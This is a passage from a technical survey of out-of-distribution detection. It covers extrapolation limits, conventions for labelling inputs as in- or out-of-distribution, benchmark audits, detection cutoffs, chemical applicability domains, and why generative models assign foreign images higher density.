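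Randomness in the outcome can also give information about inputs beyond the edge of the support. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study how to predict the effect of a combination of factors from experiments that vary one factor at a time, such as tests of single drugs. In a simple version of their model, the outcome is $Y = g(x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $g$ is an unknown increasing function. Suppose single doses go up to 1. A patient who gets a dose of 1 of one drug and has $\varepsilon = 1$ has the outcome $g(2)$, which is also the noise-free outcome for a dose of 1 of each drug. Nobody observes $\varepsilon$, but because $g$ is increasing, the highest outcomes at a given dose correspond to the highest values of $\varepsilon$.

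Noise added after $g$ instead of before it would not reveal $g(2)$. Even when the model is right, data on $g(2)$ can still be thin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a patient given a dose of 1 reaches 2 only if the noise is at least four standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 32,000 patients.

### When is full support enough?

The nominal support alone guarantees learning in one setting. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a countable set of inputs with yes-or-no labels and a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. If every input has positive training probability, some finite sample size is enough to reach any desired accuracy with any desired confidence, whatever the test distribution is. This works because any two different rules disagree on at least one input, that input eventually appears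 in the training data, and there are only finitely many pairs of rules to separate.

The theorem doesn't give the required sample size, which can be enormous when some inputs are rare in training. Suppose two rules disagree on a single input that makes up half the test data but has a training probability of $10^{-12}$. Because the training distribution has full support, the data will eventually settle which rule is right, but a 95% chance of seeing that input even once requires about 3 trillion training examples.

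Without full support, learning can fail no matter how much data there is. For any list of at least three rules, Yang and colleagues construct a training distribution that covers infinitely many inputs. Every learner trained on it has a substantial error at least half the time for at least one choice of the correct rule. With yes-or-no labels, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training distribution covers only inputs where that pair agrees, the data can't show which of the two is correct.

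This result doesn't apply to holomorphic functions, because two that agree on the whole training interval must also agree just outside it. The same is true of straight lines, which two points determine. So the end of the support prevents extrapolation only if the candidate functions can agree everywhere inside it and still differ outside, in which case more data from inside it won't help. Otherwise extrapolation is possible in principle, but the transformers of Naim and colleagues show that a trained model may still fail to do it.

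The two Gaussians and the exponential example indicate that, inside the support, a model fails where training data are thin, with density measured at a resolution that depends on the sample size and the smoothness of the function. The first experiment of Voigt and colleagues also supports this explanation. Their second experiment is better evidence about distance from the training data in one set of coordinates than about the support, because the sphere they crossed was not the edge of the nominal support.

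## How are inputs labelled in-distribution or out-of-distribution in practice?

Researchers who test OOD detectors on images usually label the test images as ID or OOD by convention, and rarely compute an effective support to do so. The same image can be ID under one convention and OOD under another. Researchers rely on conventions because they can't list every photograph, whereas Voigt and colleagues had listed every program and could use that list to draw a boundary around the familiar ones.

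### Datasets, classes and distortions

The simplest convention is to label everything in the training dataset ID and everything in a second dataset OOD. Valdenegro-Toro lists common pairs, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST with Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). Nobody has to label the inputs individually, but the labels are correct only if no image in the second dataset could belong in the first. The labels also don't specify which difference between the datasets matters. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in subject, framing and background, and a detector could separate the two datasets using any of these.

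Such dataset pairs are often easy to tell apart. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best methods already have near-perfect results on the standard pairs, and objects that nobody has clearly defined what makes a good OOD dataset.

A second convention labels inputs by class. An image is OOD if it shows something that was not among the training classes, which is a semantic shift. Leaving some classes of a dataset out of training can produce this shift while keeping the camera and the style of the pictures the same. A covariate shift doesn't make an image OOD under this convention, so a drawing of a dog is ID for a classifier trained on photographs of dogs.

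The convention only works if the classes have clear boundaries. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class, so it should be OOD. But the classifier may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, since the training data fit both tasks. In that case the cat is an unusual example of a known class, and the shift is a covariate shift.

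Researchers also make OOD inputs by distorting ID ones, for example by adding noise or raising the contrast. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for testing detectors, calls these inputs "generated", as opposed to inputs "collected" from another dataset. It says the distortion must be strong enough to turn an ID input into an OOD one. This requirement is sensible, since one altered pixel shouldn't make a photograph OOD, but it presupposes some other criterion for where OOD begins.

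Some studies use several of these conventions at once. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) counts corrupted inputs, inputs altered to mislead the model, and naturally different inputs as OOD. For malware detection, it also labels data by date, treating data from 2017 as ID and from 2018 and 2019 as OOD.

### Near and far OOD

Many benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near and far. Valdenegro-Toro defines the two by distance in feature space. Near OOD samples lie close to the boundary of the training set, where a detector easily confuses them with in-distribution samples, and far OOD samples lie well away from it. For CIFAR-10, the usual near dataset is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different classes, and the far datasets include MNIST and a collection of textures.

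*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) defines near OOD data as data from the same domain as the training data but with different classes, and far OOD data as data from a different domain. This often agrees with a definition based on distance, but the two can differ. A wolf and a teapot can both belong to the same domain as a husky but to different classes, yet the teapot is much farther from the husky in most feature spaces.

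Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of nearness, visual similarity and semantic similarity. A pencil drawing of a husky shows the same kind of dog as a photograph of one but looks very different. A photograph of a wolf looks much like the husky photograph but shows a different animal.

Whether an OOD input counts as near or far depends on the training data, however the two terms are defined. *ICONIC-444* (2026) has tasks built on images of goods such as almonds and wheat, and sorts its OOD images into near, far, extreme and synthetic. Its extreme category includes ImageNet, which most other image benchmarks treat as in-distribution.

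### Labelling by whether the model fails

Guérin et al. (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged on whether it discards wrong predictions. In this approach, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, an input is out of scope if the model gets it wrong, wherever the input came from. Their experiments show that very good results under the usual OOD labels can give a false impression of safety, and that these labels do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors.

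This seems to me the right thing to measure when deciding whether to trust a prediction, though OOD seems the wrong name for it.

Labels based on whether the model classifies an input correctly depend on both the model and the input, so retraining the model can change them. An image from outside the training source counts as ID if the model guesses its class correctly, while a mislabelled or ambiguous photograph from the training source can count as OOD. Assigning these labels also requires the correct answer, which is available in a benchmark but not in deployment.

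### "A different distribution" as a definition

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the strict definition of OOD data as data from a different distribution, which they consider ambiguous. They worry that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

A change in class proportions is enough to make a test set OOD under the definition. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* makes one of its OOD test sets from ordinary IMDb film reviews by choosing 80% positive and 20% negative ones. If half the training reviews are positive, the distribution has changed, even though each review could have come from the training source. The density ratio of test to training data is 1.6 for a positive review and 0.4 for a negative one, so the best possible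 detector flags the positive reviews. Its AUROC is only 0.65, and flagging a review for being positive makes no sense when half the training reviews are positive too. The distributions do differ, but the difference is a property of the whole test set rather than of any review in it.

Farquhar and Gal replace the single term "OOD" with four types of data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by the names, adding fog to the training photographs with software would give a transformed distribution, and photographs from another country would give a related one. Pictures of anything outside the training classes would form a complement, and computer-made patterns would be synthetic. A method that works on one type may not work on another, so they also provide a template for stating which shifts a paper covers.

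*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the broad definition for systems that learn by trial and error, but adds a description of what changed: the starting states, the observations, how the environment responds to actions, or the rewards.

### The intended distribution

Developers usually want a classifier to work on more than its training source. Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, therefore propose defining ID by the intended distribution. Their example is a classifier that separates sitting birds from flying ones, trained on birds sitting in trees and birds flying in the sky. A bird sitting on snow is ID because the developers want the classifier to handle it. A tree without a bird is OOD, even though the training set contains many trees. A photograph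 too blurry or dark to label easily is also OOD.

Formally, they take an intended distribution $D_I$ whose support is larger than that of the training distribution, and define the intended inputs as

$$X_I = \{x : D_I(x) > \epsilon\}$$

This is a level set like those used for effective supports, but of a distribution that nobody has a sample from. To approximate it, Kaur and colleagues cut the background out of the training images with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class or to the background. They tested this on a classifier for water birds and land birds, with scenes of water or land without birds as the foreign images. Five existing detectors had detection rates between 23% and 42%, while theirs reached 99%. For a classifier of grey hair, with bald men as the foreign images, the best rate rose from 29% to 74%.

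Part of this gain comes from the extra information in the segmentation network, which learned from labelled pixels what a bird looks like. The theory also assumes that cutting out backgrounds gives nearly the same distribution as sampling from $D_I$ directly. This assumption is false if birds on snow sit differently from birds in trees, and we can't tell whether they do from the training photographs.

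What counts as background depends on the task. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that a known object in a new setting should be OOD for a scene classifier but not for an object classifier.

Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes define ID data as "the samples and semantic meaning implied by the training set". The explanation that follows includes the backgrounds, poses and lighting of the training images, so the bird on snow would be OOD, although the definition alone sounds close to the intended distribution.

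### One photograph under every rule

Suppose developers train a phone app to name dog breeds using clear photographs, including many of golden retrievers. A user then photographs a golden retriever in fog, but a person can still tell the breed.

| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | OOD | The photograph is not from the training collection |
| Class | ID | The breed was in training |
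| Distortion | Unclear | The fog is real; equally dense fog added by software could make it OOD |
| Distance | ID or OOD | The result depends on the features and the radius |
| Model failure | ID or OOD | One version of the app may be right and the next one wrong |
| Intended distribution | ID | The developers want the app to work outdoors |
| Lecture-note definition | OOD | The training photographs contain no fog |

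Defining OOD inputs as those drawn from a different distribution does not determine whether a single photograph is OOD. If the fog were too thick for anyone to name the breed, the photograph would become OOD under the intended distribution, but its class would stay the same.

The labels are useful for different decisions. A developer looking for breeds missing from the app needs the class rule, since checking foggy photos of retrievers would waste time. The user wants to know whether the answer is right, and only the failure rule addresses that.

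### Familiar objects in foreign test sets

Researchers often misapply the class rule even when they agree on it. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) audited twelve test sets previously used as OOD data for ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They inspected 400 random images from each set, leaving out unclear cases, and counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of those classes, even in the background.

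In Places, a set of scenes, 59.5% of the images contained a familiar object. The share was 57.0% in Species, 25.6% in Textures and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. Only OpenImage-O, at 4.9%, and a set of iNaturalist plants, at 2.5%, were fairly clean. With 400 images, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points, which is too small to explain the larger shares.

Some class names overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Other overlaps were accidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures, or a plate next to a table knife.

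These errors penalise good classifiers. In one image, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges. Oranges are an ImageNet-1K class and flying foxes are not. A strong classifier recognised the oranges confidently, so the detector accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker classifier labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed false acceptances contained familiar objects. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would still accept about 54% of the images in Species.

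Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Many decisions depended on how a class was defined. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class lists both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species, and a photograph that fits either term could belong to it. They accepted the northern elephant seal because, unlike a sea lion, it has no external ears. They also removed ambiguous images, which makes the benchmark fairer but leaves out the borderline cases that a deployed system has to handle.

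### Separating new classes from new conditions

A clean test set can still contain a covariate shift. NINCO's images come mostly from other sources than ImageNet, so a detector might respond to the change of source rather than to the new classes. To try to remove this difference, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K and was gathered in the same way. They excluded any class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the hierarchy of names, such as frozen dessert, which is above ice cream. They also excluded all classes of living things, because the hierarchy for those is inconsistent. After 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

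They compared detectors on 13 networks under two labelling rules. New-class detection labels only images of new classes as out-of-distribution, while failure detection also labels misclassified ImageNet images that way. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the detectors. MSP, the simplest, uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score, and the others use more complex scores from the same classifier.

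| Method | OpenImage-O, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B is the best of the five methods and MSP is the worst. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is the worst, and no method beats MSP by more than 0.009. When misclassified inputs are labelled out-of-distribution, the methods rank in the exact reverse of their order on OpenImage-O.

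Yang and colleagues traced part of the reversal by comparing Max-Logit with MSP. The two methods rank the new-class images almost identically, but Max-Logit gives misclassified ImageNet images scores that look more in-distribution than MSP does. This helps Max-Logit under the new-class rule, where those images count as ID, and hurts it under the failure rule, where they count as OOD.

The drop between the first two columns fits the idea that the elaborate methods respond to covariate shift, though the two test sets also contain different classes. Other experiments support it more directly. In one, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ViM ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%. MSP still ranked the zoomed version as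 more familiar than 95.3%. Another experiment compared new-class images with artistic renderings of familiar classes at similar distances from ImageNet. ViM and two other methods detected the renderings more easily than the new-class images, even though the renderings are ID under the new-class rule.

The type of shift also matters for text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which do not. In film reviews, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background. On 14 pairs of datasets, the study compared MSP with a density method based on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

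MSP was better on the two pairs with new classes. When the five most frequent news categories were ID and the other 36 were OOD, its AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.602 for the density method. The density method was better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift. Two pairs provide limited evidence about new classes, but the result for them agrees with the study's simulations, in which both methods used exact probabilities.

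One of the background pairs also shows that a model can be just as accurate on inputs labelled out-of-distribution. A classifier trained on short film reviews was right on 93.8% of them and on 94.4% of Yelp reviews of businesses. The density method told the two sources apart with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for MSP, but this means it rejects reviews that the classifier handles well. On other pairs, the background shift reduced accuracy substantially, from 90.1% to 67.5% in the case of a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

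### The 95% cutoff

AUROC compares rankings, but a working detector needs a cutoff. Researchers usually score a held-out set of familiar inputs and set the cutoff so that the detector accepts 95% of them. They then report the share of foreign inputs it accepts, known as the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate. The accepted region is an effective support at the 95% level, with the detector's score in place of the density.

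In the flying fox example, the cutoff for both classifiers was a highest class probability of 38%. The detector therefore labels some images in-distribution even though, by the classifier's own probabilities, its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses the reverse convention. It sets the cutoff so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. The two conventions can give very different error rates. Suppose a detector's scores are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. A cutoff that accepts 95% of ID inputs wrongly accepts 25% of OOD inputs, while one that catches 95% of OOD inputs wrongly flags 61% of ID inputs. Setting the second cutoff requires a sample of OOD inputs, which a developer may not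 have.

Raising the acceptance rate from 95% to 99% increases the share of foreign inputs that the same detector lets through from 25% to 37%. *ICONIC-444* reports errors at both levels. If only one input in 1,000 is foreign, more than 98% of the flags at the 95% cutoff are false alarms.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists who predict toxicity or other properties from a molecule's structure have to define and publish which molecules their models cover. The OECD's 2004 principles for models used in regulation call for "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the set of molecules for which the model's predictions are considered reliable.

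A common way to define it uses leverage. Chemists describe each molecule by numerical descriptors, such as its weight. Let $x$ be the list of a new molecule's descriptors, with a 1 added for the intercept, and let $X$ be the table of the same numbers for the $n$ training molecules. The leverage is

$$h(x) = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$$

In a linear model, the variance in the prediction at $x$ due to fitting on a limited sample is $h(x)$ times the noise variance. With $p$ fitted coefficients, the average leverage of the training molecules is $p/n$, and a common rule places a new molecule outside the domain if its leverage exceeds $3p/n$.

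For a single descriptor that follows a standard Gaussian, the leverage is about $(1 + x^2)/n$ and the limit is $6/n$, so the domain runs from −2.24 to 2.24 and excludes 2.5% of molecules drawn from the training distribution. With ten independent descriptors, the same rule excludes only 0.04%. The factor of 3 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability level, and it is as much a convention as the 95% cutoff.

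The domain also depends on the descriptors, just as a level set depends on its coordinates. A molecule well inside the domain may contain a reactive group that no descriptor captures, so some chemists also check whether each of the molecule's structural fragments occurs in the training set. But anyone with the published definition can compute whether a molecule is inside the domain, without first deciding whether it is a new kind of molecule or a familiar one under new conditions.

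## Why do generative models give foreign images higher density than familiar ones?

Generative models often give foreign images higher densities than familiar ones. This is a problem for Bishop's 1994 proposal that a system should refuse to classify any input with a low density under a model fitted to the training data, because the proposal assumes that foreign inputs get lower densities than familiar ones.

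### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the density it assigned to unseen CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN's images of house numbers. They also trained a Glow model on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothes and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a code based on the model needs to store each brightness value in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

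| Training set | New images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

An SVHN house number takes about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 1.07 fewer for each of the 3,072 brightness values in an image. The house number's density is therefore typically about $10^{994}$ times higher.

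The whole distribution of SVHN densities was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. The gap was there throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. The same problem appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a short code. The effect goes only one way, since a Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower density than SVHN images. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all under the model trained on CIFAR-10, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

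Yet samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. Researchers call this combination the likelihood paradox, where "likelihood" means the density a model gives an input.

### A correct density can do the same

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that there is no paradox. Suppose the training data follow N(0, 1), the model has learned this density $p$ perfectly, and the foreign data follow $N(0, \varepsilon^2)$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The average log-densities are

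$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)] = \begin{cases} -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{for familiar data} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} & \text{for foreign data} \end{cases}$$

(The paper omits the minus sign in front of the first term.) With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average log density is −1.42 for the familiar data and −0.92 for the foreign data. A detector that flags low densities has an AUROC of only 0.06, because low density identifies outliers and these foreign points are not outliers. If 3,072 independent coordinates all behave like this, the density is typically about $10^{660}$ times higher at a foreign point than at a familiar one.

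Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less. The researchers approximated the log-density around the shared mean with a quadratic function, which predicts a higher density for the dataset with the smaller variance. As predicted, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of both datasets.

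Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this explanation by adding faint noise to the house numbers. Glow then gave the house numbers lower density than the CIFAR-10 photographs, although their pixel variance had risen only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but these figures fit only if 0.0064 is the standard deviation, or about 1.6 brightness steps.) Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance can't explain the paradox.

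This follows only if one measures each pixel's variance separately. Suppose the difference between two neighbouring pixels is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in familiar images and 0.001 in smoother foreign ones, and that their sum varies equally in both. A correct density then favours the foreign images. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.0064 to each pixel of the foreign images raises their average squared difference to 3.3 times the familiar value, which reverses the ranking. Yet it raises each pixel's variance by only 0.00004. SVHN may therefore still sit inside CIFAR-10 if one takes differences between neighbouring pixels into account.

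An experiment with a much simpler model supports this and shows that the paradox doesn't require a deep network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10's pixels. Using its density to detect SVHN images gave an AUROC of 0.02, worse than the 0.16 of a PixelCNN++ model. SVHN's house numbers are therefore closer to the mean than CIFAR-10's photographs are, measured in standard deviations along each direction, as in Zhang and Wischik's example.

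### Typical sets or estimation errors?

Even if house numbers lie within the CIFAR-10 distribution, that doesn't explain why the model never generates them. In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues compare them to the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, which has the highest density but is far from the shell where samples land.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that this explanation places house numbers inside the support of CIFAR-10. They find this implausible because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. They also point out that no detector is perfect when the supports overlap. This second point is weak, because a detector can still be almost perfect. N(0, 1) and N(40, 1) have the same support, yet a cutoff at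 20 misclassifies only about one in $10^{88}$ draws.

They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In Carpenter's example of 100 trials, each with a 75% chance of success, the sequence of 100 successes is not typical. But replacing one of the typical sequences with it gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. So being small and holding nearly all the probability are not reasons to prefer the typical set.

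Zhang and colleagues think that the true density of house numbers is probably zero and that the models have estimated it wrongly. A small error is enough to give foreign images higher density than familiar ones. Suppose a million familiar images are equally probable and 10,000 foreign images have probability zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each of them becomes more probable than any familiar image. The log-probability of each familiar image falls by only 0.01, so the error would barely show in an ordinary test of fit. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% is enough.

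The same reasoning works for Glow's huge density ratio. Suppose the model generates a house number once in a billion samples but gives house numbers $10^{994}$ times the density of photographs. The region of house numbers must then have about $10^{1003}$ times less volume than the region of photographs. In 3,072 dimensions, it only needs to be about 2.1 times narrower in each dimension. Zhang and colleagues consider this difference plausible because far more combinations of pixels give a textured image than a smooth one.

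Researchers trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST. With ordinary training, using low density to detect MNIST digits gave an AUROC of 0.097. With an added penalty for giving digits high density, the AUROC was 1.000, while the average log-density of unseen clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So the network can give clothes high density and digits low density. But the researchers had to show it digits during training, so the experiment doesn't establish whether better estimation from clothes alone would have the same effect.

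Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the rankings don't simply reflect the training distribution. They trained new models on a single CIFAR-10 image, the cluttered training picture to which three kinds of model had all given the lowest density. They then ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density and compared the ranking with that of a model trained on the full dataset. The rank correlation was at least 0.94 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence, and at least 0.84 for Glow. Both ranked simple images highest without having been trained on any. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13, and seemed to give higher density to images that resembled the training picture. Glow's ranking comes partly from its architecture, since an untrained Glow model already had a correlation of 0.48.

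One picture can't determine the density of CIFAR-10, so much of the ranking must come from the networks and how they learn. The true density could also favour smooth images. The simple Gaussian doesn't show whether it does, because a model that is too simple can peak where there is no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a fitted Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose peak at 0 is far from typical of the data. This happens, for instance, when the data form tight clusters around −1 and 1.

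### High density in a thin region

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a region can have a high density but almost no probability. They use a three-dimensional model with two separate Gaussian clusters. The familiar cluster is a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The foreign cluster is a thin thread, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two, and it holds a share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at the centre of each cluster is proportional to its share of the probability divided by the product of its standard deviations, so

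$$\frac{p(\text{foreign centre})}{p(\text{familiar centre})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the model generates a foreign point once in a million draws, but its density is 1,000 times higher at the foreign centre than at the familiar one.

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay in the dense region. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. A region of low dimension has little volume, so it can have high density but a tiny probability. This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If house numbers had a higher dimension than photographs, a model that assigned them high density would also assign them high probability and would generate them.

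Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local dimension in a flow using the Jacobian of the map from the Gaussian to the image. Its singular values are the factors by which the map stretches perpendicular directions. Directions with a factor near zero add almost no width, so the estimate is the number of factors above a cutoff. For diffusion models, the researchers add slight noise to the image many times and use the network to compute the direction back to the dense region each time. These directions are perpendicular to the surface of likely images, so the surface's dimension is the total number of dimensions minus the number of independent directions. The researchers set the cutoffs using neighbouring training images.

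Their detector flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local dimension is low. The table gives AUROCs, with the training dataset first in each pair. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces.

| Model and score | FashionMNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density only | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow, density and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
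| Diffusion, density only | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, density and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the new method. Its detector uses two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate. Kamkari and colleagues score the detector using the best pair at each rate. Finding that pair requires foreign images, which a deployed detector would not have.

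Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause because their models also give foreign images higher density than images the models themselves generated. A model's density is exactly right for its own samples, so estimation error can't explain that result. But the model can still be wrong about real photographs. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the true density of house-number images under CIFAR-10 is close to zero, so they disagree with Zhang and colleagues less than they suggest, since both papers describe an error confined to a region with very little probability.

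The shell explanation also relies on a small volume, but it applies even if the density is correct. Samples of photographs almost never land near house numbers, so it is hard to tell from them whether the density there is correct. Either way, a change of coordinates could reverse the ranking, as Le Lan and Dinh showed.

### The typicality test

If foreign images can have densities that are too high, a detector should flag unusual densities in both directions. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of $M$ images:

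1. Estimate the model's entropy $\hat H$ by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of $M$ images from familiar data held back from training, and compute how far each batch's average of $-\log p(x)$ is from $\hat H$.
3. Set the threshold $\varepsilon$ at the value that 99% of these distances stay below.
4. Flag a new batch $x_1, \dots, x_M$ if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \varepsilon$$

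The first step would normally average over samples from the model, since $\hat H$ is meant to estimate the model's entropy, but detection was markedly better when it averaged over training images. The two averages would agree if the model fitted the data perfectly, so the difference is a sign of estimation error.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. This doesn't show that the shell explanation is right because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the test would also catch images to which the model mistakenly assigns high density.

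The test fails when familiar and foreign images have similar log-densities. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged only 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, although with a VAE it flagged 99% of two-image batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average log-density closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the new faces.

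Results are weaker for single images, because individual log-densities vary more than averages. Wang and colleagues flagged images whose density under PixelCNN++ was far above or below the median for familiar images. This raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.69 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.77 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from testing single images with a diffusion model, but its foreign data were only SVHN and two kinds of artificial image.

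Another version of the test uses the flow's Gaussian coordinates $z$ and flags images whose distance from the centre is not close to $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, point out that the distance discards almost everything about $z$. In five dimensions, the point $(\sqrt{5}, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ is only mildly unusual and lies at exactly the expected distance. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent point has one coordinate 55 standard deviations from the mean and still passes the test.

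The distance also leaves out the Jacobian term of the log-density. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 images has a rank correlation of 0.998 with this term and only 0.59 with the density of $z$. However, Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same paradox in a version of Glow where the Jacobian term is constant, so the term isn't the root cause.

### Corrections as comparison distributions

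Other methods divide the familiar density by a second density $q$. Zhang and Wischik show that they are all density-ratio tests with different guesses about foreign data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio is the best possible score if the guess is right. In their Gaussian example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, using the true foreign density as $q$ raises the AUROC from 0.06 to 0.94.

The background correction, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a second model trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. The alterations should destroy the objects but preserve the background. If an image's background $x_B$ and object $x_S$ are independent, and both models give the background the same density, it cancels:

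$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_B)}{q(x_S)\,q(x_B)} \approx \frac{p(x_S)}{q(x_S)}$$

This correction therefore assumes that foreign images have familiar backgrounds and scrambled objects.

The complexity correction, from Serrà and colleagues, uses an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. If the compressor stores image $x$ in $L(x)$ bits, the score is

$$S(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x)$$

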